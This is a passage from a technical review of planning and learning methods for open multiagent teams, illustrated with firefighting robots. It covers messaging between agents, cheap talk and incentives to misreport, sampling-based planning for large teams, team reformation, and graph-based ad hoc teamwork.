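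This paper's experiments lack a comparison with the same planner made to assume that every neighbour is always present, so the 31.5-point lead of after-the-fact agents over the heuristic in configuration 6 might come entirely from planning ahead, whether or not the plan allowed for absences. In *PLATO*, Saleh Abadi and colleagues list the paper among those showing that explicit reasoning about presence improves a system's behaviour. The experiments support only the narrower claim that, among agents that all reason about presence, those with better estimates of how fast their neighbours run dry do better in some layouts.

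Trying to predict its partner can also make an agent perform worse. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) gave household chores such as clearing a table to a simulated human and a robot, each controlled by its own large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). Over 1,000 tasks, they varied whether each agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room, whether the two pooled what they knew about objects, and whether each had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. Seeing the partner's activity reduced wasted effort with every model, and pooling knowledge cut the time taken by up to 25%. Having to predict lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and information. Some of the correct predictions merely named what the partner was already doing.

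This evidence bears only indirectly on openness, since the partner never left the house and the four models were far from the strongest of 2026. The wildfire planner also uses predictions differently, weighing a set of probabilities against the rewards, whereas the language models wrote down a single guess and then acted with it in view. Still, the evidence suggests that information about what a partner is doing can be more useful than a guess at what it will do next, and a robot hidden by smoke might itself supply that information.

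### What a robot can report

Kakarlapudi, Anil and colleagues gave the firefighting robots a way to do this in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open Multiagent Systems* (2022). They built on the communicative I-POMDP (CI-POMDP), which Gmytrasiewicz developed from the I-POMDP in *How to Do Things with Words* (2020). In a CI-POMDP, sending a message is an action that may reduce the sender's reward and changes only what others believe. The receiver treats the message as another observation.

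Messages in the original framework are probability distributions that let an agent share part of its belief about the world. Kakarlapudi and colleagues replace them with four options: "have suppressant", "nearly out of suppressant", "out of suppressant" and no message. They also record each neighbour's presence inside the planner's model of that neighbour, as Eck and colleagues do. They call the result the open agent CI-POMDP.

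A receiver judges a message by asking which kinds of sender would have sent it. In the experiments, the planner expects its neighbours to report their condition honestly 95% of the time and spreads the other 5% evenly over the three remaining options. Suppose that robot 1 is again 90% sure that robot 2 is present, and then receives "out of suppressant". An empty robot sends this with probability 0.95, and one with suppressant with probability 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The belief that robot 2 is still able to fight falls to

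(0.9 × 0.017) / (0.9 × 0.017 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

Robot 1 thus learns nearly as much from a single message as from three failed attempts on the fire, and it wastes no suppressant. The message also identifies who has left, which robot 1 could not learn from the fire. A message saying "nearly out of suppressant" is even more useful because it arrives before the departure.

The planner handles silence poorly. It assigns the same small probability to a robot sending nothing whether the robot's tank is full or empty, so a missing message does not change its belief. Gmytrasiewicz notes that silence can be informative, and in an open system it often should be, since a robot destroyed by the fire cannot report that it is gone.

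Messages also make planning harder. The method of Kakarlapudi and colleagues looks ahead by simulating possible futures, and each step branches according to what the agent does and what it then observes. In one example, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and three neighbours has 2 × 2 = 4 branches per step without messages. With four possible messages, the agent has 8 combinations of action and message, and it may receive any of 4³ = 64 combinations of messages from its neighbours, which makes 8 × 2 × 64 = 1,024 branches. Kakarlapudi and colleagues expect communication to matter most in small teams, and leave larger teams to future work.

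### Why agents that reason in levels stay silent

An unintended consequence of the CI-POMDP is that its agents may expect no benefit from communicating. For example, robot 1 might have a full tank and be able to reach only a large fire. Putting it out is worth 40 to the team, which happens with probability 0.8 if both robots spray it but never if only one does. Robot 2 can help, or it can put out a small fire alone for a guaranteed reward of 20.

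Robot 1 reasons at level 1, so it treats robot 2 as a level-0 agent, which has no model of how others think and assumes that they act at random. Robot 1 therefore expects robot 2 to assume a 0.5 probability that robot 1 will spray, value the large fire at 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16, and go to the small one. If robot 2 knew that robot 1 was ready, it would value the large fire at 32 and join in. The team's expected reward would rise from 20 to 32, so a message would be worth sending if the penalty for sending it were below 12.

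But a standard level-0 agent cannot use messages, so Robot 1 concludes that sending one would achieve nothing and leave it worse off. It also expects to receive none, because an agent that does not model others has no reason to send them messages. A level-2 agent models its neighbours as level-1 agents, which neither send messages nor expect them, so it also stays silent. The same argument applies at every higher level.

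Gmytrasiewicz had already identified the problem and proposed that level-0 agents take messages literally. A literal speaker sometimes announces its belief to "no one in particular". A literal listener updates its own belief to a weighted average of that belief and the message, without considering why the speaker sent it. This method suits messages that are probability distributions, but not messages such as "nearly out of suppressant".

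Kakarlapudi and colleagues therefore define two functions. The function f predicts what a sender will do from the message it sends. In the wildfire tests, f predicts that a sender reporting a full tank will fight the largest fire, one reporting a nearly empty tank will favour a smaller fire, and one reporting an empty tank will do nothing. If no message arrives, f treats all actions as equally likely. The function g generates the level-0 agent's own messages, which are honest 95% of the time. In the example, the message "have suppressant" now leads a level-0 robot 2 to expect robot 1 at the large fire, so robot 1 has a reason to send it. Once level-1 agents have a reason to communicate, agents at higher levels do too.

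Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, call this a workaround, since the designer has to decide in advance what each message means. Their listener learns these meanings by counting how often each message arrives in each state of the world, using a Dirichlet distribution as before. If it has received 10 messages in a given state, and 8 of them were "out of suppressant", it estimates the probability of that message in that state as (8 + 1)/(10 + 4), or about 0.64. The 1 and the 4 come from adding one imaginary observation of each of the four messages.

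In a test on a standard puzzle, where an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, the listener had roughly recovered the true frequencies after 30 steps. An open system would be harder because the listener keeps no separate record for each sender. If one robot left and a less reliable one replaced it, the old counts would carry over to the newcomer.

### Where messages helped and where they hurt

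Kakarlapudi and colleagues tested their method in three setups, with 50 runs of 15 steps each. All the agents shared a reward of 20 for putting out a small fire, 50 for a medium one, 125 for a large one and 300 for a huge one. They compared the method with the same planner without messages. Both versions reasoned about presence, so the experiments measure the value of communication. Like the 2016 baselines, they don't show how much reasoning about presence helps.

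In the first setup, two robots each had a small fire of their own, and another fire needed both of them. Robots that could send messages fought the shared fire first and earned significantly more than silent robots, which started with their own fires. The third setup had bigger fires and a mix of ground robots and helicopters. The silent team again started with the smaller fires, while messages enabled the other team to put out the huge one.

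In the second setup, messages made the robots perform significantly worse. Two of the fires needed two robots each, and a third, larger one needed all three. Messages encouraged the robots to start with the largest fire, but this failed whenever one of them ran dry or switched to something else. By the time they turned to the smaller fires, these had burned out.

In these tests, a tank has a 0.25 chance of dropping a level with each spray. After four sprays each, there is a 55% chance that neither of two robots that began with full tanks has run dry, and a 40% chance that none of three has. After six sprays, the chances are 29% and 15%. The function f makes the problem worse because it is based on the assumption that a robot with a full tank will stay long enough to fight the largest fire. The robots learned accurately enough from the messages who was there at the start, but their plan depended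 on which of them would last until the end.

Kakarlapudi and colleagues then raised the penalty for sending a message in steps from 0 to 1. The robots sent fewer messages as the penalty rose, and their rewards did not fall significantly. This suggests that many of the messages sent without a penalty were unnecessary and that the planner could pick out the useful ones. However, the highest penalty was only a twentieth of the reward for a small fire, so the tests do not show what happens when the penalty is large.

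At the start of a run, about half of the messages in the first and third setups were "have suppressant", which was true. Later, the messages matched the robots' next actions better than the contents of their tanks. A robot with half a tank that meant to attack the shared fire had reason to send "have suppressant", because it believed that its neighbours would take this to mean "I am going to the big fire". In effect, the robots had learned to coordinate by sending false reports about their tanks. This does little harm if everyone understands the code, but a listener that took the message literally would expect the sender to stay longer than it could.

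### When a false report pays

Those robots shared a reward, so they had no reason to exploit one another, but agents in other settings may have one. The CI-POMDP does not assume honesty, and Gmytrasiewicz models agents as sincere only to the extent that sincerity benefits them. An agent that receives a message should therefore consider what the sender would gain from being believed.

Game theorists study this as *cheap talk*, meaning messages that don't reduce the sender's payoff and don't commit anyone to anything. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two views that economists have sometimes held, that cheap talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and that nobody should ever believe it. According to *Issues in Communication Game*, such a message can be informative only if what the sender wants the receiver to do depends on the sender's private information.

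Robots with a shared reward meet this condition. If robot 1 has suppressant, it wants robot 2 to join it at the large fire. If its tank is empty, it wants robot 2 to go where a single robot can be useful, so in both cases it gains by telling the truth. Suppose instead that robot 1 belongs to a landowner and cares only about the fire beside that owner's land, which robot 2 has some chance of shrinking alone. Robot 1 then wants robot 2 at that fire whether its own tank is full or empty, so it will send "have suppressant" in both cases. If robot 2 understands this, it will ignore the message. An agent can also gain by pretending to be absent. If the others could put out a fire without robot 1, it might report an empty tank and save its suppressant for a fire near its owner's land.

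*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a game in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. Messages that cost nothing to send then carry no information, even if both sides can talk. But if sending a message costs some types more than others, messages become partly informative, however small the difference. A fire service could create such a difference by fining robots that report having suppressant and then fail to spray, although it would need some way to catch them.

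Expecting to meet again can also keep agents honest. As Gmytrasiewicz observes, a liar may gain now but lose later, when nobody believes it. Suppose that a false report gains a robot 10 at once but loses it 2 at every later step because others cooperate less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future loss is worth 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18, so the robot does better to be honest. If the robot also has a 0.25 chance of leaving for good at each step, the effective discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The future loss is then worth only about 4.2, so the robot does better to lie. Absences for refilling do not weaken the incentive in this way, as long as the others recognise the robot when it comes back.

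Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz warn that their listener, which learns from experience, may fall for a bait and switch, in which a sender tells the truth until the listener trusts it and then lies.

The agents that Kakarlapudi and colleagues tested are vulnerable to false messages. They plan at level 1, so they treat every neighbour as a level-0 agent, which by construction is honest 95% of the time and never has a motive to lie. If robot 1 is again 90% sure that robot 2 is present and receives a false "have suppressant", its odds that robot 2 is present rise from 9 to 1 to 513 to 1. If the fire then fails to shrink, as in the first example, robot 1 will spray five times in vain before it considers absence more likely, compared with twice if it had received no message. A level-2 listener could suspect the lie sooner, because its model of the sender includes a reason to lie. But computation often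 grows exponentially with the number of levels, and planners rarely go beyond the second.

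## Planning for large teams and for teams that can be re-formed

The planner that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested in 2016 handled five robots. When Eck and colleagues tried it on a wildfire problem with ten, it had not produced a usable policy after almost a week. Their own method plans for 40 to 50 robots in 5 to 20 seconds. It estimates what the whole group will do, much as a pollster estimates a vote, and gives up detail about individual robots.

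### Counting actions instead of robots

A *joint action* lists what every agent does at one step. Fifty robots with four options each have 4⁵⁰ joint actions, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, the number in Eck and colleagues' largest test. Only the number of robots of each type at a fire matters, so the planner can replace the joint action with a *configuration*, which records how many agents of each type take each action. Fifty robots of a single type with four options have only 23,426 configurations. In the tests, which included ground robots and helicopters, the number of configurations ranged from 15,256 to 9,662,576.

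This step loses nothing as long as agents of the same type have the same effect. The planner still has to work out how likely each configuration is, which requires predicting what its neighbours will do. If it modelled all of them, it would have to update each neighbour's presence and choose an action for each one at every step of every future it considered.

### Polling the neighbours

Eck and colleagues' planner models only a sample of a robot's neighbours. It predicts what each one will do, counting absent robots as idle, and calculates what share of the sample will take each action. It then assumes that the same shares hold for all robots of that type.

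Suppose a robot has 50 neighbours of one type and models 18 of them. It predicts that 9 will spray a large fire, 6 will spray a small one and 3 are away refilling, so the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The planner applies these shares to all 50 neighbours using a *multinomial distribution*, which describes the counts that result when each agent picks an action independently with the same probabilities. A large fire takes at least 20 robots, and with a share of 1/2, the chance that at least 20 of the 50 neighbours will be there is 0.94. The chance of getting the 30 needed for a huge fire is only 0.10.

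The number of neighbours to model comes from the theory of surveys:

n ≥ Nk² / (N − 1 + k²), where k = t / (2e)

N is the number of neighbours of one type, n is the number to model, and e is the largest acceptable error in a share. The value t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 2 for 95% confidence. The formula is the usual margin of error for a poll, solved for n, with a correction for samples that make up much of the population. It assumes a share of one half, where the margin is widest, so n is larger than necessary when nearly all the neighbours do the same thing.

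With 50 neighbours and an acceptable error of 0.1, the formula gives 33.9, so the planner must model 34 of them. For an error of 0.2, Eck and colleagues give 18, but the exact result is just above 18, so strictly the planner needs 19.

| Neighbours of one type | Number to model for an error of 0.1 | Number to model for an error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 19 |
| 100 | 51 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 26 |
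| 10,000 | 98 | 27 |

The numbers level off at 99 and 27 as the number of neighbours grows. Polling therefore saves far more work in a group of thousands than in the groups of 40 to 50 that Eck and colleagues tested. In those groups, an error of 0.1 still requires modelling about two-thirds of the neighbours.

Their paper describes the error as proportional to √n, which would mean that modelling more neighbours makes the estimate worse. This must be a slip, because their formula implies that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the population is large, and Eck and colleagues' conference poster also describes it as falling as n grows. In a large population, halving the error takes about four times as many modelled neighbours. In a group of 50 it takes fewer than twice as many, because by then the planner has modelled most of the group.

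When a fire needs a fixed number of robots, an error of 0.1 in the estimated share can greatly change the chance that enough of them will be there. In the example above, the planner estimated a share of 0.5 for the large fire and a 0.94 chance that enough neighbours would be there. That chance drops to 0.55 if the true share is 0.4, and to 0.08 if it is 0.3.

### How much the error bounds guarantee

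Eck and colleagues also prove that polling can cause only a bounded error in the probability of each configuration and a bounded *regret*, which is the reward the planner loses compared with an optimal plan.

For teams of this size, the bounds are too loose to be useful. With 50 neighbours who can either spray or do nothing, an estimated share of 0.5 for each action and an acceptable error of 0.1, the first bound guarantees only that the estimated probability of an even split is off by less than about 1,022. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this is correct but uninformative. The regret bound multiplies this figure by the number of configurations, among other factors.

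The bounds also leave out the error that comes from assuming the true counts follow a multinomial distribution, although they do account for wrong shares. Suppose one neighbour is certain to spray and another is certain to do nothing. If the planner models both, its shares are exactly right and the bound on its error is zero. Yet the multinomial distribution gives a probability of only 0.5 that exactly one of them sprays, when the true probability is 1. The published algorithm has the same error, because it draws a fresh action from the shares for every neighbour, including those it has modelled. Even if its models showed that exactly 25 of 50 neighbours were certain to spray, it would still draw fewer than 20 sprayers 6% of the time.

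### Searching ahead with simulations

The planner uses these estimates in I-POMCP-O, a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which evaluates actions by simulating many possible futures and averaging the results. It plans only from the agent's current situation, whereas the 2016 planner prepared a policy in advance.

Each simulation starts by sampling the current state of the fires and the condition of each modelled neighbour from the agent's belief. The algorithm picks an action for the agent, polls the modelled neighbours and draws a configuration from the result. It then simulates one step, in which fires grow or shrink and neighbours leave or return, and records the agent's observation and reward. The tree stores every sequence of actions and observations reached so far. When a simulation reaches a new sequence, the algorithm adds it to the tree and takes random actions up to the planning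 horizon. It then uses the total discounted reward to update the average for each action taken along the way. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average.

To decide which action to try next, the algorithm adds a bonus to each action's average:

average reward + c√(log V / v)

V is the number of times the search has reached this point, v is the number of times it has tried this action there, and the constant c sets the size of the bonus. Because of the bonus, the search later tries again an action that did badly in its first few simulations.

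The running time is proportional to the number of simulations, the number of steps in each and the number of modelled neighbours. Modelling 19 neighbours instead of 50 leaves time for up to 2.6 times as many simulations, which would cut the random error in each average by almost 40%. The planner would then estimate the consequences of its own actions more precisely, though with less information about its neighbours.

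### Five tests with 40 to 50 robots

Eck and colleagues ran each of five setups 100 times. They compared their planner, I-POMCP-O, with the random-fire heuristic from the 2016 experiments and with agents that used the Nested-MDP, the simpler decision problem that I-POMCP-O uses to model an agent's neighbours. I-POMCP-O earned significantly more reward than both in four setups. In Setup 4 it only matched the Nested-MDP agents, which all fought one shared fire while the I-POMCP-O agents spread out.

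In Setup 5, which had the most shared fires, the Nested-MDP agents never put out a fire. The layout's symmetry gave them no reason to prefer one fire to another, so they chose at random and never gathered enough robots at the same fire.

Modelling fewer neighbours improved performance in Setups 2 to 5, according to the paper, although the poster mentions only Setups 2 to 4. The robots also put out more fires with less suppressant. Eck and colleagues attribute this to running more simulations in the same planning time. In Setup 1, the simplest, modelling fewer neighbours reduced performance. This fits their explanation, because the search could run enough simulations there even with every neighbour modelled.

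Eck and colleagues identify a second cause in Setup 5, where an incomplete sample broke the symmetry by making agents favour one shared fire over another. Part of the gain therefore came from a useful bias, and a simple tie-breaking rule might have achieved the same. Giving every version the same number of simulations would separate the two effects, but Eck and colleagues fixed the planning time instead. If they are right that small samples help by allowing more simulations, the advantage should shrink as robots get faster computers or more time to plan.

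### Where a poll of neighbours would mislead

In Eck and colleagues' method, the planner draws enough neighbours of each agent type that can take each action, so the sample is not entirely random, and agents with many options are the most likely to be included. Eck and colleagues see this as an advantage because such agents are influential and hard to predict, but it can also distort the estimate. Suppose that all 50 neighbours can reach fire A but only 10 can also reach fire B. A random sample of 18 would include about four of those 10. If the planner adds four more to improve its estimate for fire B, they make up 8 of the 22 modelled neighbours, or 36%, although they are only 20% of all neighbours. If all 10 go to fire B, the planner will predict 18 robots there, because the published formula does not correct for the uneven sampling.

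A single decisive agent causes a similar problem. If only one of the 50 robots can clear a blocked road, the selection rule ensures that the planner models it. But each robot in a sample of 18 represents 2.8 robots in the full group, so the planner will calculate a 77% chance that at least two robots are clearing the road. Treating the robot as its own type would avoid this, but that isn't possible if the robot stands out only temporarily, for example because it alone has a full tank. A random sample of 18 would miss it 64% of the time.

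Departures that happen together are harder to handle than independent ones. If each of 50 robots has an even chance of being present at the next step, the chance of having the 30 needed for a huge fire is 0.10 when they come and go independently but 0.5 when they travel as one convoy. I-POMCP-O can represent the convoy only if its simulator makes the modelled robots leave together, and taking more samples will not help if the simulator draws each departure separately.

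A bigger sample won't help if the planner misunderstands all its neighbours in the same way, for instance by assuming that they reason less deeply than they do, because every model in the sample will contain the same mistake. The planner also needs to know the total number of agents, so the method cannot account for agents it doesn't know about.

### Members who decide when to leave

A team that plans together, as in the Open Dec-POMDP, can decide when a member should go instead of only forecasting departures.

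Mouaddib and Jeanpierre (2011), in *Decentralized decision‐making technique for dynamic coalition of resource‐bounded autonomous agents*, study a group that may be larger than its task requires. Three robots might be needed to control a fire but only one to finish putting it out, and the other two would then waste time and suppressant by staying. The agents have no central controller, but each can observe the effects of the others' actions. Mouaddib and Jeanpierre had already posed the problem in *Dynamic Coalition of Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents* (2007).

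In the Coal-DEC-MDP model, each agent estimates how far the task has progressed and decides whether to stay. These decisions are difficult because they depend on one another. If two robots are fighting a fire that now needs only one, and both follow the rule "leave when one robot is enough", both will leave and the fire will grow again. A joint plan can prevent this by giving them different rules. For example, robot 2 leaves when the intensity falls to 1, and robot 1 stays until the fire is out.

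The model covers one coalition working on one task, and Mouaddib and Jeanpierre leave multiple coalitions to future work. This is a limitation because the value of leaving usually depends on where else the agent could be useful. *Optimizing coalition formation for tasks with dynamically evolving rewards* considers many tasks, again using firefighters as its example. Each fire has at most one coalition, which can be reorganised while it works. Fires keep developing even when nobody is fighting them, and the reward for putting one out falls with delay.

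### When an emergency can take members away

A police officer may have to leave a patrol to respond to an accident, whatever the patrol had planned. Agrawal and Varakantham (2017), in *Proactive and Reactive Coordination of Non-dedicated Agent Teams Operating in Uncertain Environments*, call teams whose members can be called away like this *non-dedicated*. They assume that the planner knows each member's probability of leaving at each step, and that members leave independently of one another.

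One simple approach is to scale down each agent's expected contribution by its chance of having left, so an agent with a 50% chance of having left counts as half an agent. In tests with 4 to 10 delivery agents on a grid, this approach did poorly, and at worst it did worse than ignoring departures. It includes no plan for other agents to take over a departed agent's tasks.

Agrawal and Varakantham's best method instead samples scenarios that specify which agents leave and when. It prepares an initial task allocation that works well across the scenarios, and a second allocation for each set of departures that might have occurred by a chosen time, such as step 6 of 10. This two-stage plan did about as well as replanning from scratch after every departure, and sometimes better, because replanning never allowed for further departures. Replanning took 10 to 30 minutes. The two-stage plan could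 take up to three hours to compute in advance, but using it took milliseconds.

That method needs a central planner to allocate the tasks. Agrawal, Varakantham and Yeoh (2018), in *Decentralized Planning for Non-Dedicated Agent Teams with Submodular Rewards in Uncertain Environments*, turn to teams whose members each follow their own policy but share a reward. They rely on the reward being *submodular*, which means that each additional agent adds no more than it would have added to a smaller group. In their patrolling problem, σ officers at a station protect a fraction

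1 − (1 − ε)^σ

of its value, where ε is the effectiveness of one officer. If ε is 0.7, one officer protects 70% of the value, two protect 91% and three protect 97.3%.

This allows a *greedy* method, which chooses the policy that adds the most value, then the policy for another agent that adds the most to the first, and so on. A general theorem guarantees that this method earns at least half of the best possible reward. This worst case can occur with just two officers. Suppose ε is 1, two stations are worth 100 each, and officer A can reach both while officer B can reach only the first. If the greedy method happens to send A to the first station, B adds nothing, and the team earns 100 instead of 200.

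Recomputing even a greedy plan takes time, so Agrawal and colleagues prepare several joint plans in advance, each of which adds the agents in a different random order. Each agent's policy takes account only of the agents added before it, so if the last one leaves, the others' policies still fit together. When an agent leaves, the team switches to the best of the prepared plans in which that agent comes last. If there isn't one, the team picks a plan with the agent near the end, and the agents after it move up to fill the gap. With 20 agents, 20 well-chosen orders are enough to put each agent last once, but putting every pair in the last two places, to prepare for two departures, takes 190.

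In patrolling tests with 5 to 40 officers, up to five of whom could leave, switching to an existing plan did almost as well as computing a new one. Switching took milliseconds, while replanning took between 15 seconds and 28 minutes. In a second problem, where sensors track moving targets and may break down, replanning took up to 40 minutes.

Agrawal and colleagues state in their abstract that the methods achieve more than 90% of the optimal reward on benchmark problems, but their results support this only for some of the patrolling tests. After producing a plan, they can calculate an upper limit on the best possible reward and compare the plan with it. In the patrolling problem, plans reached at least 90% of this limit in the best cases, and the highest figures came with 40 officers and only 10 stations. With that many officers per station and an ε of 0.9, almost any sensible plan protects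 nearly everything. In the sensor problem, the prepared plans reached only 55% to 73% of the limit. They may be closer to optimal than these figures suggest, since the limit can exceed what any plan could achieve.

The guarantee of one half applies only to the plan made at the start for a team that stays complete, and to each new greedy plan made after a departure. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the reward for a whole operation, with one plan before a departure and another after it, may not be submodular, in which case the theorem does not apply.

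It does not apply to Eck and colleagues' wildfires either, where nine robots have no effect on a small fire but ten do. This is the opposite of diminishing returns, and a greedy planner that adds one robot at a time would calculate no benefit from sending the first. The model also assumes that members who leave never return, so it suits a wrecked robot better than one that has gone to refill.

### Spare members or replacements

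Planners can also prepare for departures when they choose a team's members. In *Recoverable Team Formation*, Demirović, Schwind and colleagues (2018) compare building in spare capacity with planning to repair the team after a loss. In their example, the members are health facilities in an earthquake zone of nine districts. The cheapest set of facilities that serves every district costs 60, but if an earthquake destroys one of them, restoring the service costs up to 80 more. A set that still serves every district after any single loss costs 140. A third set costs 80 to build and at most 20 to repair after such a loss.

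If a loss is certain, the third option, the repairable set, has the lowest worst-case cost, at 100 against 140 for each of the others. If a loss is unlikely, the cheapest set may be better. If p is the probability of losing one facility and every repair is the costliest possible, the cheapest set has an expected cost of 60 + 80p and the repairable set 80 + 20p, so the repairable set is better only if p is above one-third. Demirović and colleagues note that the most expensive set is appropriate when the service must never lapse. Repairs also require replacements at short notice, which a firefighting team in a remote forest cannot assume.

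### Choosing a new team at every step

In Cohen and Mouaddib's Team-POMDP, the planner decides which agents are active, so it can use changes of membership to improve the team instead of having to cope with them. A bigger team is not always better, because agents can get in one another's way or cost more than they contribute. In the test problem, excavators clear debris from the roads to burning houses, and fire trucks put out the fires. The team may need an excavator at first and a second fire truck later.

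With n agents there are up to 2ⁿ possible teams, each with its own joint actions. Cohen and Mouaddib try to identify good teams early with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each team has a separate rating for each history of observations, since a team that suits a blocked road may not suit an open one. All teams start equal. The algorithm, called MELO, lets each team play out the rest of the problem at random and treats every pair of teams as opponents in a match, which the team with the larger reward wins. It then updates the rating E of each team:

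E ← E + κ(W − L)

W is the actual result, L is the result that the current ratings predict, and κ sets the size of the adjustment. Beating a higher-rated team therefore raises a rating more than beating a lower-rated one. The ratings guide a Monte Carlo tree search towards promising teams.

In preliminary tests, MELO quickly learned to avoid teams made up only of excavators, which can clear a road but cannot put out a fire. Cohen and Mouaddib acknowledge that it also sometimes excluded good teams, but they do not explain why. Two features of the method could be responsible.

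A match records only which team won, not by how much. Suppose one team always earns 10, while another earns 100 in 40% of simulations and nothing in the rest. The second team averages 40, but it loses 60% of their matches and gets the lower rating.

Random play also makes coordination look less valuable than it is. If a fire needs three trucks and each truck has four options, all three will randomly choose that fire in only one step out of 64 on average. The team may look useless even though it would easily put out the fire with a good plan.

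Cohen and Mouaddib describe planning for team reformation under uncertainty as a new problem, although *Team Formation for Reformation in Multiagent Domains* (2003) had already considered how to form teams with later changes in mind. Cohen and Mouaddib's planner chooses actions based on everything the team has observed, but an excavator sees only its own part of the scene. They leave for future work how to split the joint plan efficiently into policies that the agents can carry out separately.

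## Learning to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates who come and go

The planners described so far start with a model of how fires behave and how their neighbours reason. A robot that joins strangers from another fire service may have no model of either, so it has to learn from experience. *Open ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of training one agent, the *learner*, to cooperate with teammates that follow policies it does not control and that enter or leave without notice. The teamwork is "ad hoc" because the agents cannot train together or agree on a plan beforehand. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first method designed for this problem, and several later methods build on it.

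In their model, a teammate's *type* is whatever determines how it behaves, such as a habit of going to the nearest fire. A teammate keeps the same type from arrival to departure. The learner sees the whole state, including who is present and what everyone did on the previous step, so smoke is not a problem for it. It cannot see types and has to infer them.

### Why a fixed number of inputs is a problem

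A standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs. If four numbers describe each teammate (two for its position, one for its tank and one for its last action), a network built for two teammates has eight inputs for them and none for a third.

One workaround is to reserve input slots for the largest team expected and fill the empty ones with placeholder values. But if the learner never has more than two teammates in training, the slots after the second always contain placeholders, so the network doesn't learn to use real data there. It also has to learn separately how to interpret the same teammate in each slot.

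A *graph neural network* avoids both difficulties. It treats the agents as points in a graph and their relationships as the lines between them. It applies the same small network to every point or line, then combines the results. When a teammate arrives, the small network runs a few more times.

### How Graph-based Policy Learning chooses an action

Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) first infers each teammate's type. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, condenses what a teammate has done into a list of numbers called a type vector. The network learns to produce vectors that help GPL's later stages, without being given the true types, so teammates that behave alike should end up with similar vectors.

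GPL deletes a teammate's vector when it leaves and gives every arrival a vector of zeros, so it treats a robot that leaves to refill and then returns as a new teammate. This does no harm in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, which assign a new random type to each agent that re-enters. But a real robot would probably behave as it did before, and the learner would have to learn that behavior again.

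Next, a graph neural network uses the type vectors to predict how likely each teammate is to take each action. The prediction for one teammate can depend on which other teammates are present. The learner trains this network on the actions it has seen its teammates take.

GPL then estimates how much reward will follow from the actions of the whole team, not just from the learner's own. This helps with what researchers call credit assignment. If two teammates put out a fire while the learner sprays at nothing, a simple learner will credit its own useless action with the reward. GPL can credit the teammates instead. It splits the value of a joint action into a term for each agent and a term for each pair:

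Q(a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)

Here aⱼ is the action of agent j, Qⱼ is what that action contributes by itself, and Qⱼₖ is what the actions of j and k contribute together. All the terms also depend on the state and the agents' types. One small network produces every individual term and another produces every pair term.

The learner has to choose before it knows what the others will do, so GPL averages over its predictions. If the learner is agent 1, the value of its action a₁ is

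Q̄(a₁) = Q₁(a₁) + Σⱼ E[Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Q₁ⱼ(a₁, aⱼ)] + Σⱼₖ E[Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)]

where j and k now stand for teammates only, and E is the average weighted by the predicted probabilities. The split keeps this manageable. With nine teammates that have five actions each, averaging over whole joint actions would take 5⁹ = 1,953,125 terms for each action of the learner. The formula above takes 991.

GPL trains its two value networks by comparing the estimated value of the team's actions with the reward received plus the discounted value of the learner's best action at the next step. It adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. This is a form of *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method. Rahman and colleagues call this version GPL-Q. They also test GPL-SPI, which picks actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen.

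### The formula with two teammates, then one

Suppose the learner can spray a large fire or a small one. Robots 2 and 3 will each spray the large fire or do nothing, and GPL predicts that they will spray with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. Spraying the large fire contributes 1 by itself, and every pair of robots that spray it contributes another 6. The small fire is worth 6 to the learner.

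| Term | Learner sprays the large fire | Learner sprays the small fire |
|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 1 | 6 |
| Robot 2 alone | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Robot 3 alone | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learner and robot 2 | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 0 |
| Learner and robot 3 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0 |
| Robots 2 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Total after robot 2 leaves | 4.5 | 6.5 |

When both teammates are present, the learner should go to the large fire. When robot 2 leaves, the three terms that involve it disappear, and the small fire becomes the better choice. The learner needs no retraining and no placeholder for the missing robot. In practice, GPL would also revise its prediction for robot 3, which might be less likely to fight the large fire without robot 2.

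The term for robots 2 and 3 is the same in both columns, so it never affects which action the learner prefers. It matters only in training, where GPL needs the total value of a situation. The other terms use each teammate's probability separately, so the learner would choose the same action whether robots 2 and 3 always sprayed together or tended to take turns.

Splitting a team's value into individual and pair terms would be a serious mistake at a fire that needs three robots. Suppose that putting out the fire is worth 8 and that one or two robots achieve nothing. Under the split, the value with all three spraying must equal the sum of the three two-robot values, minus the sum of the three one-robot values, plus the value with nobody spraying. These are all zero, so the formula gives 0 instead of 8. A trained network would produce some compromise, such as giving two robots part of the credit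 that only three can earn. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the split can reduce the learner's returns under some reward functions.

### Larger teams than in training

Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in three simulated games. In level-based foraging, agents collect objects on a grid, and they can lift an object only if their levels add up to at least the object's level. An object of level 3 may therefore need three agents of level 1, a case that pair terms cannot represent. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters must corner a moving prey, and a hunter that approaches it alone receives a penalty. In FortAttack, the learner helps defend a fort and can shoot attackers.

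The teams had at most three agents in training and five in testing. In foraging and Wolfpack, each teammate stayed for a random number of steps and then waited outside for another random number of steps, whatever the learner did. In FortAttack, agents left when an opponent shot them, so the learner's actions could affect who was present.

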